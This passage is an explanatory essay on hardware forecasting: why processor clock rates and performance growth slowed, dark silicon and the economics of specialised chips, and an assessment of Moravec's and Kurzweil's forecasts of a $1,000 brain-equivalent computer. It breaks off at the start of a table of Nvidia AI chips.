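| 2007 roadmap | 2010 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

*The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2007) cut expected growth in clock rates to about 8% a year. But it started from 4.7 GHz, which few chips reached, and still projected 14.3 GHz for 2022. Clock rates have risen slowly since then. Intel's Core i9-14900KS of 2024 can reach 6.2 GHz, but only briefly and on one or two of its cores.

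Gelsinger's forecast of a billion transistors was much better than his forecast of clock rate. *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026), the opening chapter of John Hennessy and David Patterson's standard textbook on computer architecture, gives 1.17 billion for the newest Intel processor in the book's 2010 edition. Gelsinger had made both forecasts in one sentence by extending existing trends, but only the transistor trend continued. He was within 20% on transistors and wrong by a factor of at least five on clock rate.

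### Why the clock rate stopped rising

A circuit uses energy each time it switches, because it has to charge and discharge its own capacitance, meaning its capacity to hold electric charge. Charging a capacitance C to a voltage V takes C × V² of energy from the power supply. If this happens f times a second, the power is

dynamic power = C × V² × f.

Hennessy (2020) used this formula in a lecture to explain why power became the main constraint on processors. Voltage matters most because it is squared. Under Dennard scaling, voltage and the transistors' dimensions both fell by a factor of 1.4 with each generation. The table shows one generation on a chip of constant area, with and without the drop in voltage.

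| | Voltage falls, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of transistors | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance of each | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Voltage squared | ÷ 2 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Clock rate | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power of the whole chip | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

Once the voltage stops falling, power rises by 40% each generation even with the clock rate held constant, because the number of transistors grows faster than the capacitance of each one shrinks. A manufacturer that can't remove more heat has to lower the clock rate, leave some transistors idle or do the same work with less switching.

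Voltage stopped falling because transistors leak. A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage on its gate, the part that controls it, passes a threshold. To keep a transistor fast at a lower supply voltage, designers have to lower the threshold too. But some current still flows below the threshold. It falls by roughly a factor of ten for each tenth of a volt, and this rate depends on temperature and not on the transistor's size. Lowering the threshold by a tenth of a volt therefore makes a switched-off transistor leak about ten times as much. Across hundreds of millions of transistors, this leakage heats the chip even when it is idle.

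The 2001 roadmap took this into account and accepted the leakage. It projected that the supply voltage of fast processors would fall from 1.1 volts in 2001 to 0.6 in 2010. Andrew Kahng, who chaired the roadmap's design group, showed the consequences in *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002), a set of slides in which the threshold voltage falls from 0.19 volts to 0.02 over the same period and leakage rises 300-fold.

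Shape of Code notes that manufacturers had difficulty getting below about 1 volt. Power at a given clock rate was therefore (1.0/0.6)² = 2.8 times what the roadmap assumed. Dividing the 11.5 GHz forecast for 2010 by 2.8 gives 4.1 GHz, not far above what Intel sold that year. This check is rough because it leaves out leakage and because the roadmap also allowed a fast chip to draw 218 watts by 2010, up from 130 in 2001. Still, the voltage forecast was wrong by enough to explain most of the error in the clock forecast.

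A significant current also leaked through the gate's insulating layer when the layer was less than about seven atoms thick. In 2007 manufacturers switched to an insulator based on hafnium, which could be thicker without weakening the gate's control. This reduced leakage through the insulator, but leakage below the threshold still kept the voltage from falling as before. Because the decline in voltage slowed gradually, sources differ on when Dennard scaling ended, with Hennessy and Patterson putting it at about 2004 and Shape of Code at 2007.

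Clock rates would have grown more slowly even without the heat. Each clock cycle has to be long enough for a signal to pass through a chain of logic gates. Designers had been shortening these chains by dividing each instruction into more, smaller steps. Kahng attributed half of the past growth in clock rates to faster transistors and half to shorter chains. He estimated that a cycle could not practically be shorter than 14 to 16 simple gate delays, and concluded in 2002 that clock rates could no longer double with every generation. The roadmap he was presenting already assumed this slower growth, but its forecast for 2010 was still three times too high.

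Intel's engineers also expected heat to become a problem. In the paper with the 20 to 30 GHz forecast, Gelsinger calculated that if existing trends continued, the power of new processors would soon become "prohibitively large for any practical application". Design & Reuse's *Intel unveils 'building blocks' for 10-GHz processors* reported that Intel still planned chips of 10 to 20 GHz but warned that with conventional transistors they might one day give off as much power as a nuclear plant. The company was counting on new transistors to solve the problem. A few designs ran at higher clock rates than the rest. The National Research Council committee mentioned IBM's POWER6 at 4.7 GHz, but regarded it as a possible exception and thought that power consumption might even push clock rates down.

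A 10 GHz processor's performance would also have risen less than its clock rate. With the 60-nanosecond memory delay of an AMD Opteron from about 2005, it would have waited 600 cycles for each isolated memory request, compared with 228 at 3.8 GHz.

### The slowdown in single-processor performance

Gelsinger's paper also explained what designers could do instead. Under a rule named after his colleague Fred Pollack, performance grew with the square root of a processor's area, so a new design with twice the area of the old one, made with the same technology, was only about 1.4 times as fast. Two copies of the old processor fill the same area and are almost twice as fast as one on work that divides evenly between them. This became the best option once designers could no longer raise the clock rate. Intel cancelled its projects for faster single processors in 2004, according to Hennessy and Patterson.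 That September, according to Intel's *Keynote Transcript*, its president, Paul Otellini, described multi-core processors as one of the industry's two new "inflection points".

Additional cores help only with work that several of them can do at once. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speedup from n cores when a share s of the work has to run on one core:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

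If s is 10%, eight cores make a program 4.7 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. Programmers also had to rewrite their software to use the cores, whereas a faster clock had sped up old programs without any changes.

Hennessy and Patterson track results on SPEC's integer benchmarks, a set of ordinary programs such as compilers. The doubling times below are calculated from the growth rates.

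| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1986 | 25% | 3.1 years |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | over 6 years |
| Since 2015 | 9% | 8 years |

If growth of 52% a year had continued from 2003 to 2022, processors would have become about 2,850 times as fast. At the rates in the table they became about 15 times as fast, so extending the earlier trend would have overestimated their speed by a factor of about 190. The gap for a single core may be wider, because since 2007 the best scores have come from compilers that automatically spread some of the work over several cores.

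Growth first slowed in 2003, because processors had reached the power limit and it was difficult to find more instructions in a program that could run at the same time. Hennessy and Patterson attribute the slower growth after 2011 partly to Amdahl's law, and the slow growth since 2015 to a slowdown in Moore's law. They calculate that under Moore's law a 2022 processor should have had 106 billion transistors, while Apple's M2 had 20 billion. This comparison somewhat overstates the slowdown, because the M2 was one of Apple's smaller laptop chips.

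### Dark silicon

Dark silicon is the part of a chip that has to stay switched off because the chip would overheat if everything ran at once. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues estimated in 2011 how much of it there would be. They started with measurements of more than 150 real processors and kept those that no other processor beat on both speed and power, or on both speed and area. This gave them the lowest power and area at which a core could reach a given speed. They then used forecasts of how transistors would shrink to project these cores into future generations. Finally, they modelled chips with many cores, within a fixed area and power budget, and looked for the combination that ran a set of parallel programs fastest. They tried chips with a few large cores, chips with many small ones like a graphics processor, and mixtures of the two. Their model used an upper limit for performance and a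 lower limit for each core's power use, so its results were optimistic.

Even so, Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues projected that 21% of a chip would have to stay off at the 22-nanometre generation, then a year away, and more than half at 8 nanometres. (These names once referred to the size of a transistor's smallest features.) They projected an average speedup of only 7.9-fold by 2024. The industry's usual target, a doubling with each of the five generations in between, would have given 32-fold. They described the shortfall as nearly 24-fold, but 24 is the difference between the two numbers, and the ratio is about four.

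One research group also measured this trend in the laboratory by covering 40 square millimetres of chip with copies of a small arithmetic circuit and limiting the power to 3 watts, about as much as a phone can shed as heat. At the 90-nanometre generation only 5% of the circuits could run at full speed, and at 45 nanometres only 1.8%. The usable share fell by a factor of 2.8 in two generations. The power formula with a fixed voltage predicts a factor of 4, so the voltage or the transistor speed probably did not follow the simple rule. The shares are much lower than in the study by Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues because the power budget was small and arithmetic circuits run hotter than caches, which fill much of a normal processor.

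In *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable*, Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011) argued that designers didn't have to leave parts of a chip dark to stay within a power limit, and would do better to run all the cores more slowly. Intel did much the same with the server processors that McCalpin compared, adding cores while lowering the clock rate. Many processors now run all their cores at a moderate clock rate when a program can use them, and raise the clock rate of a few when the others are idle. The most recent server chips in Hennessy and Patterson's chart have base rates of about 3 GHz and can reach 5.1 GHz. Whether a chip slows its cores or leaves some idle, it still can't use all of its transistors at full speed at the same time.

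### Why specialised circuits use less energy

When power is fixed, a processor can do more operations per second only if each takes less energy. With 100 watts and a billionth of a joule per operation, it can do 100 billion operations per second. Halving the energy per operation doubles that rate. Borkar and Chien, in *The Future of Microprocessors*, therefore called energy efficiency the new fundamental limit on performance.

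A general-purpose processor uses most of its energy on work other than arithmetic. To add two numbers, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it, read the numbers from temporary storage, send them to the right circuit and store the result. A circuit that always does the same sequence of additions needs no instructions and can pass each result straight to the next step.

Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips*, measured how much efficiency chips lose through this flexibility. Their test case, first published in 2010, was an encoder that compresses high-definition video in the H.264 format. Software on a chip with four general-purpose processors needed 500 times as much energy per frame as a circuit designed only for this task. To match the circuit's speed, the software would also have needed 500 times the chip area.

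They then changed the processors one step at a time to find out where the energy went. Improvements that would help many kinds of program, such as applying one instruction to many numbers at once, cut energy use by a factor of 7, from about 500 times that of the dedicated circuit to about 71 times. More than 90% of the remaining energy still went to overhead. Next they added large units that were built for particular parts of H.264 and did hundreds of operations per instruction. These units cut energy use by another factor of 25, to about three times that of the dedicated circuit, but were useless for anything except video compression.

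Dark silicon made specialised circuits attractive because a chip that can't power all its transistors at once has area to spare. A video encoder can occupy some of that area, and it uses very little power while it sits idle for most of the day. When someone records a video, the chip switches the encoder on and the general-purpose cores can idle. Gelsinger had recommended such "special-function" blocks in 2001 for the same reason. Phone makers later put many of them on one chip, and AI companies came to rely on chips made almost entirely of circuits for neural networks.

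H.264 was a favourable example, however, because video compression repeats simple operations on small numbers in a fixed order, and a standard ensures that the task won't change for years. Designers can build much less of a program into a circuit if it branches often or changes every month.

### The economics of the fast lane

Specialised chips had existed for decades, but before the mid-2000s they seldom made commercial sense outside large markets such as graphics. Thompson and Spanuth (2019), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, attributed the earlier success of general-purpose processors to a cycle. The first computers were so expensive that only a few users, such as the military, could justify them. Their purchases funded better and cheaper chips, which attracted more users, whose purchases funded further improvements.

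In the final version of the article, Thompson and Spanuth (2021) argued that this cycle was running in reverse. Applications that gain from specialised chips and have enough customers to pay for them move to a "fast lane", while the others remain in a "slow lane" of general processors. As customers leave, less money is available to improve general processors, which gives the next group more reason to leave. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Decline of Computers as General Purpose Technology* (2021), a summary of a talk by Thompson, describes the process as self-reinforcing. According to The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending*, deep learning and cryptocurrency mining also drew users towards specialised chips.

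Whether a specialised chip is worth making depends on the number of buyers, the speedup and the rate at which general processors improve. The number of buyers matters because design is a fixed cost. If a chip costs $50 million to design, this adds about $600 to the price of each of 83,000 chips, but only $5 if the company sells 10 million. The speedup and the rate of improvement together determine how long the chip stays ahead. If general processors improve by a fraction g each year, they catch up with a chip that is S times as fast after

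ln S / ln(1 + g) years.

The table applies this to three of Hennessy and Patterson's growth rates.

| Initial speedup | Growth of 52% a year | Growth of 23% a year | Growth of 9% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 8 years |
| 10 | 5.5 years | 11 years | 27 years |
| 100 | 11 years | 22 years | 53 years |

If a company in the 1990s had spent two years designing a chip twice as fast as a general processor, general processors would have caught up before it finished. If general processors improve by only 9% a year, the same chip would stay ahead for six years after it was finished. Thompson and Spanuth calculated that with a market of about 83,000 processors, a specialised chip had to be 100 times as fast as a general one to be worthwhile in 2000–2004, but only twice as fast in 2008–2013.

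The table supports the direction of this change, but its size depends on how fast general processors improve. At 23% a year, the rate until 2011, a twofold advantage lasts just over three years, which is little time to recover $600 per chip. At under 12%, the rate from 2011, it lasts more than six years. A threshold as low as 2 is therefore plausible only if general processors improved slowly throughout the period. Even then, programs with few users stay on general processors. With 1,000 buyers, the $50 million design would cost each $50,000, which rules it out for a program that only a few schools or laboratories run.

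The reverse cycle is harder to confirm than the break-even calculation. General processors slowed in 2003, before specialised chips had taken much of their market, so a loss of customers can't have started the slowdown. Thompson and Spanuth themselves name the breakdown of Moore's law as the driving force. Hennessy and Patterson explain the later drops without referring to lost revenue. Falling demand may have made those drops worse, but the growth rates alone don't distinguish its effect from that of the physical limits.

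### Limits of specialisation

The 500-fold saving in the video encoder comes mostly from removing overhead, which designers can do only once. After that, a specialised chip improves mainly when designers find a better way to do the task or get more and better transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) argued in *The Accelerator Wall* that the gains from specialisation will therefore shrink as transistor counts stagnate. The wall in the title is the point at which the gains run out.

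An article on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional association for computer architects, gives two examples. Bitcoin miners repeat one fixed calculation, the SHA-256 function. Once engineers had built it into a circuit and made a few one-time improvements, the design hardly changed, and further progress had to come from better transistors. Graphics chips, by contrast, have plenty of work to do in parallel, so they get faster with every additional arithmetic unit. But each unit needs more transistors and more power, so these chips will run into the same power limit that stopped general processors.

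The evidence for neural networks is mixed. Researchers who modelled chips of about 800 square millimetres found that going from 12-nanometre to 3-nanometre transistors makes typical deep-learning work at most 2.9 times as fast, whereas traditional scaling rules would give a factor of 8. This agrees with Fuchs and Wentzlaff. But the same researchers designed a 12-nanometre chip that, in their model, outperformed leading AI chips made at 7 and 5 nanometres. Designers had evidently not yet used up the gains from better architecture for this kind of work.

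Cost may also be a limit. The case for filling dark silicon with specialised circuits depends on spare transistors being nearly free, as they were while the cost per transistor kept falling. Hennessy pointed out that once this decline slows, transistors cost money even if nobody uses them. Each rarely used circuit must then be worth its share of the chip's price, which matters most for cheap devices.

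General-purpose processors are still improving. In the 2026 edition of their textbook, Hennessy and Patterson put performance growth at 9% a year, based on measurements that run to about 2022. At that rate, performance rises 2.4-fold in a decade, compared with 66-fold at the 1990s rate. Someone who replaces a ten-year-old home computer will notice the difference even in programs that no one has adapted to specialised hardware.

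## The forecast of a brain-equivalent computer for $1,000

Around the turn of the century, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that a home computer with the raw power of a human brain would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later predicted the same by around 2020. Both estimated how many calculations the brain does per second, then extrapolated the falling cost of computing to find when a $1,000 machine could match it. Graphics cards for home PCs reached Moravec's figure for arithmetic at roughly the price and date he gave. But he thought the machine would also need 100 terabytes (TB) of memory, and in 2026 that much DRAM costs about a thousand times his budget for the whole computer.

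### From the retina to the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood fairly well what it does, and robot vision programs did similar work. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. An efficient program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

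1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second), a common measure of processor speed at the time. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. This allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec thought that was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, but enough for programs that imitate what groups of a thousand neurons do together.

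Moravec checked his estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so at chess Deep Blue was equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, because nobody had measured that share.

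Moravec based the date on the cost of computing. According to him, the computing power a buyer got for a given price had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. His 1999 magazine article *Rise of the Robots* mentioned a $1,600 Apple laptop with just over 500 MIPS, or about 310 MIPS per $1,000. Reaching 100 million MIPS per $1,000 from there takes about 18 doublings. A $1,000 brain-equivalent computer would therefore arrive in 2017 if computing power doubled every year, in 2026 if it doubled every 18 months, and in 2036 if it doubled every two years. Moravec's forecast of the "2020s" allowed for slower progress than the yearly doubling he saw in the late 1990s.

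### Memory in proportion to speed

Moravec estimated the brain's memory by counting synapses, the junctions between neurons, where most of that memory seems to be stored. He assumed that each of 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte, which gives 100 million megabytes, or 100 TB. The brain would then have one megabyte for each MIPS.

Computers had kept roughly the same ratio of memory to speed for half a century. The first electronic machines had a few thousand bytes of memory and did a few thousand calculations per second. A medium-sized computer of 1980 had a million bytes and did a million calculations per second. Both figures were about a billion for a supercomputer of 1990 and a trillion for the largest of 1998. Dividing memory by speed gives the time a computer needs to run through its memory once, which was about one second for all of these machines.

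Moravec attributed this constant ratio to what customers wanted. Apple sold several Macintosh models with the same processor, which ran at half a MIPS. The original 1984 model, with an eighth of a megabyte, seemed very fast but could run only small programs. A later model with four megabytes could run large programs, but intolerably slowly. Buyers kept the ratio steady by spending any extra money on whichever would help them more, speed or memory.

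This argument gives a good reason for the uniform-scaling assumption, as long as the prices of speed and memory fall together. Customers can choose how to divide their money between the two, but they don't control the prices. If the price of memory falls more slowly than the price of arithmetic, a buyer who insists on one byte per calculation has to spend a growing share of the budget on memory. Most buyers will accept less memory, and programmers will write software that needs less.

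Moravec also noted that audio and video processors were an exception, with many MIPS for each megabyte, because they do a lot of work on a small amount of data. Graphics cards, which later became the cheapest source of arithmetic, are of this type. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a 2022 card for home PCs, has a peak speed of 82.6 trillion FLOP/s and 24 billion bytes of memory. That is about 3,400 calculations per second for each byte, compared with one under Moravec's rule.

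### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil's earliest forecast of this kind, in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* (1992), gave speed and memory different dates. He estimated the brain's speed at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He expected chips to double both their number of computing elements and the speed of each element every 18 months, so a computer built to imitate neurons would become four times as fast in that time and match the brain's speed by 2012. Memory would only double every 18 months and would not match the brain's until 2019. Kurzweil was right that arithmetic would grow faster than memory, but half of the growth he expected in arithmetic was to come from rising clock rates, which levelled off in the mid-2000s.

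In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil kept the figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and predicted that a $4,000 device would reach it by 2019. The blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) quotes the passage and compares the prediction with Apple's iMac Pro. The post first credits the iMac with about 3 billion operations per second because its clock runs at 3.2 GHz, which repeats the old mistake of using clock rate to measure performance. It then gives a more realistic figure of 11 trillion FLOP/s for a version costing over $10,000. That version is still about 1,800 times too slow, and it cost more than the predicted price even after inflation, since $4,000 in 1999 was worth about $6,000 in 2019.

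The $1,000 forecast is from 2005. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near*, collected three estimates based on programs that reproduce what a part of the brain does:

- Moravec's retina calculation gave 10¹⁴ calculations per second.
- Software that locates sounds, the work of at least a thousandth of the brain's neurons, also gave about 10¹⁴.
- A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum gave 10¹⁵.

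He then used 10¹⁶ to be on the safe side. His chart of computing costs put that much power in a personal computer by 2025. He brought the date forward from 2025 to around 2020 because specialised chips could do repetitive work more cheaply, and because users could borrow idle time on other computers over the internet. The second reason is odd in a forecast about price, since the $1,000 doesn't buy the borrowed computers.

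For memory, Kurzweil estimated that an expert knows about 100,000 "chunks" of knowledge in a field, such as chess positions or the meanings of words. If these are 1% of everything a person knows, the total is 10 million chunks. At a million bits per chunk, this comes to 10¹³ bits, or 1.25 TB. He expected that much memory to cost $1,000 by around 2018, based on the chip industry's roadmap, which also overestimated clock rates. His second estimate, for a model that records every connection between neurons, was 10¹⁸ bits, or 125,000 TB, 100,000 times as much.

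### The slowdown in price-performance

Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts, which studies how AI might develop, checked in 2017 whether computing was still getting cheaper at the usual rate. It looked mainly at graphics processors, because they cost much less per FLOP/s than ordinary processors, cloud computing or supercomputers. For one dataset, it combined the theoretical peak speeds of Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips with their launch prices. For another, it used archived web pages from the benchmarking company Passmark, which ranked graphics cards by measured performance per dollar.

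AI Impacts (2017) found that computing power per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous 25 years. For 2011 to 2017, the peak figures suggested a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years, and the Passmark figures suggested one every 12 years. The other columns below are calculated from these rates.

| Time for a tenfold gain | Growth per year | Doubling time | Gain in 20 years |
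|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 78% | 1.2 years | 100,000-fold |
| 10 years | 26% | 3.0 years | 100-fold |
| 12 years | 21% | 3.6 years | 46-fold |
| 16 years | 15% | 4.8 years | 18-fold |

The data were poor. Grace (2017) found conflicting prices and speeds, and some of the new figures showed computing to be much cheaper than past trends predicted, even though its price performance was improving more slowly. The older trend also used different measures, which may explain part of the change, though she doubted it. Analyses from the early 2020s commonly found that price performance doubled every two to three years, or grew tenfold every 7 to 10 years. That is faster than AI Impacts had found, but about half the earlier rate.

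The slowdown also weakens one of Kurzweil's main defences. He argued that the exact figure for the brain's computing capacity hardly mattered, because underestimating it a thousandfold would delay his forecast by only about eight years. If computing per dollar grows tenfold every 12 years, the same error would delay it by 36 years.

Moravec also changed his forecast, and in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) he described how his estimates had developed since the 1970s. The table adds the dates from his later articles.

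| Time of forecast | Brain's calculations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | Project costing billions of dollars | After about ten years of work |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | 2020s |
| 1999 | 10¹⁴ | Personal computer | 2029–2039 |
| 2008 | 10¹⁴ | Personal computer | 2028–2038 |

Grace (2015) read the last forecast, which appeared online in 2009, as a retreat caused by slower falls in cost, but Moravec had already moved the date back in 1999. The passage she quoted, from Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), is about the computers that robot builders used. Before 1990 these became cheaper and smaller while staying at about 1 MIPS. After that, their price and size changed less and their power grew. Moravec's two articles imply that the typical PC became about 100 times as powerful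 between 1999 and 2008, doubling every 16 months, so he had little reason to see a slowdown.

### What the parts cost in late 2026

By 2023, arithmetic had become almost cheap enough for Moravec's forecast. AMD's Radeon RX 7600, a graphics card then priced at $270, has a peak of 21.4 trillion FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers. Five of them cost $1,350, not counting the rest of the computer, and have a combined peak of 1.07 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Moravec's $1,000 in 1998 is equivalent to roughly $2,000 after inflation, so these cards fit his budget. The RTX 4090 can multiply matrices of 16-bit numbers at 330 trillion FLOP/s, so one consumer card can exceed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for suitable programs.

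The 100 TB of DRAM alone would cost far more than $1,000. That is 100,000 gigabytes, so each dollar per gigabyte adds $100,000 to the total. DRAM for home computers sold for roughly $3 a gigabyte in mid-2025, before the memory shortage raised prices, and costs about $10 a gigabyte in late 2026. The table applies these prices to both forecasts and uses the RX 7600's launch price for arithmetic.

| | Moravec, 1998 | Kurzweil, 2005 |
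|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic required | 10¹⁴ per second | 10¹⁶ per second |
| Cost of arithmetic | $1,300 | $126,000 |
| Memory required | 100 TB | 1.25 TB |
| Cost of memory, mid-2025 | $300,000 | $3,750 |
| Cost of memory, late 2026 | $1,000,000 | $12,500 |

Retail prices vary between shops and types of memory, but not nearly enough to make Moravec's forecast correct. For 100 TB to cost $1,000, DRAM would have to sell for one cent a gigabyte. Even before the shortage, it cost 300 times as much.

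Kurzweil's forecast was wrong mainly about arithmetic, because he assumed that a brain does 100 times as many calculations as Moravec thought and stores an eightieth as much. The same hardware can therefore have too little memory by Moravec's estimate and too little arithmetic speed by Kurzweil's. Kurzweil's memory forecast was too low by a factor of about 4 in mid-2025, seven years after the date he gave.

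Hard disks are much cheaper than DRAM. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) estimated that a brain stores 10 to 100 TB and that disks with that capacity cost $300 to $3,000, at $30 per TB. But Moravec's machine would run through its memory in about a second. Twenty 5 TB disks, each delivering 200 million bytes per second, would take almost seven hours to read all 100 TB. Reading it in a second would require 10¹⁴ bytes per second, about 100 times the bandwidth of an RTX 4090. That card has roughly the arithmetic throughput of Moravec's brain, but a hundredth of the bandwidth and a four-thousandth of the memory.

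### Why MIPS and FLOP/s differ

The arithmetic comparison above treats one instruction as equal to one floating-point operation, which is a rough approximation. MIPS counts every instruction a processor completes, including those that fetch data, compare values or decide what to do next, and each instruction can depend on the result of the one before. FLOP/s counts only arithmetic, and a graphics card reaches its peak only when thousands of circuits apply the same instruction to different numbers at once. If a program branches often or waits for scattered data, most of those circuits sit idle.

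Grace converted Moravec's estimate with a formula that other researchers had fitted to a range of existing computers:

millions of FLOP/s = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

For 100 million MIPS this gives 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, about a third of the direct figure. However, an average over many computers is a poor guide to a specialised chip. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) rates Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess but only about 1,000 MIPS for general use. Detecting edges at a million points is the kind of repetitive work that graphics cards do well, so the conversion is probably fair for the retina. Nobody knows whether the rest of the brain's work is equally suited to them.

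### Measuring communication instead

AI Impacts also compared brains and computers by how fast they move information internally, measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS). TEPS is the score in Graph500, a supercomputer benchmark that began in 2010. The program creates a huge random network of points joined by connections called edges. From a starting point, it visits all the connected points, then all the points connected to those, and so on. It repeats this from 64 starting points and reports how many edges it follows per second. This takes very little arithmetic, but most edges lead to an unpredictable place in memory, often on another processor, so the speed depends on how quickly the machine can fetch scattered data.

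Since a brain can't run the benchmark, AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimated its score by treating each signal through a synapse as one traversed edge. It multiplied 180 to 320 trillion synapses by an average of 0.1 to 2 signals per second, which gives 18 to 640 trillion traversed edges per second (TEPS). The best supercomputer at the time, Sequoia in California, reached 23 trillion. The method is useful because researchers can count signals between neurons more easily than calculations inside them, and because the brain devotes a lot of energy and tissue to sending those signals. But it assumes that following an edge does the same job as sending a signal between two neurons, and it ignores everything that happens inside a neuron.

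AI Impacts' *The cost of TEPS* put the price of hardware at about $11,000 per billion TEPS, based on the Sequoia supercomputer. An iPad cost about the same per TEPS, so using cheaper devices would not have lowered the total. At that price, a machine with the brain's TEPS would have cost between $200 million and $7 billion in 2015. The table starts from 2015 prices and projects when each machine would cost $1,000, both at the old rate of progress and at the slower rate that Grace reported in 2017. The two rows for arithmetic use AI Impacts' 2015 price of $3 per billion FLOP/s.

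| Estimate of the brain | Cost in 2015 | $1,000 at tenfold every 4 years | $1,000 at tenfold every 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s | $100,000 | 2023 | 2039 |
| Kurzweil, 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | $30 million | 2033 | 2069 |
| TEPS, low estimate | $200 million | 2036 | 2079 |
| TEPS, high estimate | $7 billion | 2042 | 2097 |

Measuring the brain in traversed edges per second (TEPS) instead of using Moravec's estimate of its arithmetic speed delays the forecast of a $1,000 brain-equivalent computer by 13 to 19 years at the faster rate and by 40 to 58 years at the slower one. The arithmetic dates are probably too late because they are based on a price of $3 per billion FLOP/s, which was about what top supercomputers cost, and graphics cards were much cheaper. By 2023, 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s cost about $400 at the price of the RX 7600 graphics card.

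The TEPS dates have the opposite problem. Graph500 was too new to show a trend, so AI Impacts assumed that TEPS per dollar would grow as fast as FLOP/s per dollar. It based this on eight leading supercomputers, which all achieved 1 to 2 billion TEPS for each trillion FLOP/s. This shows that the two measures were roughly proportional across machines of similar age, but not that they would remain so. The widening gap between Linpack and HPCG scores suggests that they would not, and that TEPS would become cheap later than the dates in the table.

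### The case for Moravec's forecast

Moravec's central claim, that AI would improve as fast as researchers got cheap computing power, held up well. He argued that robots and AI programs had made little progress between 1960 and 1990 because researchers had only had computers of about 1 MIPS. The AI boom came when they had machines in roughly the range he had named. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, does about 10¹⁵ calculations per second on 16-bit numbers, ten times his figure for the brain. He also expected developers to train programs on very large computers and then copy the results to cheap ones. He suggested that the large computers might be 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, far less than the clusters of tens of thousands of chips that AI companies now use.

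The missing memory may matter less than its price suggests. Moravec's assumption of one byte per synapse was a guess, and nobody knows how much of what synapses store a program would need to copy. The largest openly released language models of 2025 had about a trillion parameters, which take up 1 TB at 8 bits each. That is close to Kurzweil's lower estimate and a hundredth of Moravec's. These models don't do everything a brain does, but they show that a program can use language well with far less than 100 TB. Even 1 TB of DRAM would have cost $3,000 in mid-2025, so a $1,000 computer would still have too little memory under the smaller estimate, though the shortfall would be much smaller.

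Grace questioned the price limit instead. A $1,000 machine that works 40 hours a week for three years costs 16 cents an hour, far less than almost any worker's wage. She calculated that a machine able to replace someone paid $50 an hour would be worth about $1 million. In mid-2025, that budget would have bought both the arithmetic speed and the memory that Moravec specified, and in late 2026 it could barely do so. The expense would be justifiable for a company but not for a household.

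Moravec's figure for the brain's arithmetic is also uncertain. His estimate rose a hundredfold between 1974 and 1998, and AI Impacts collected estimates from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The highest are for simulations that reproduce the chemistry inside cells, which Moravec never thought necessary. If he was right, 10¹⁴ may be a reasonable figure, but the fact that a graphics card can reach 10¹⁴ FLOP/s doesn't confirm it.

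## AI chips since 2012: arithmetic outpaces bandwidth on each chip

Since about 2012, researchers have trained neural networks mainly on graphics processors and on chips built for the same work, such as Google's TPUs. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's best data-centre chip of 2025 had 32 times the memory bandwidth of its 2012 equivalent, and either 21 or 3,800 times the arithmetic throughput, depending on the number format. In the formats that AI programs use, arithmetic grew much faster than bandwidth until 2022. Since then the two have grown at similar rates, largely because buyers have paid for more and faster memory.

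### Nvidia's chips from 2012 to 2026

The table gives throughput in trillions of FLOP/s. The 32-bit column covers a chip's ordinary arithmetic units, and the 16-bit column also includes matrix units, which Nvidia introduced with the V100.

| Chip | Year | 32-bit throughput | 16-bit throughput | Bandwidth (TB/s) | 32-bit FLOP per byte | 16-bit FLOP per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 3.9 | – | 0.25 | 16 | – |
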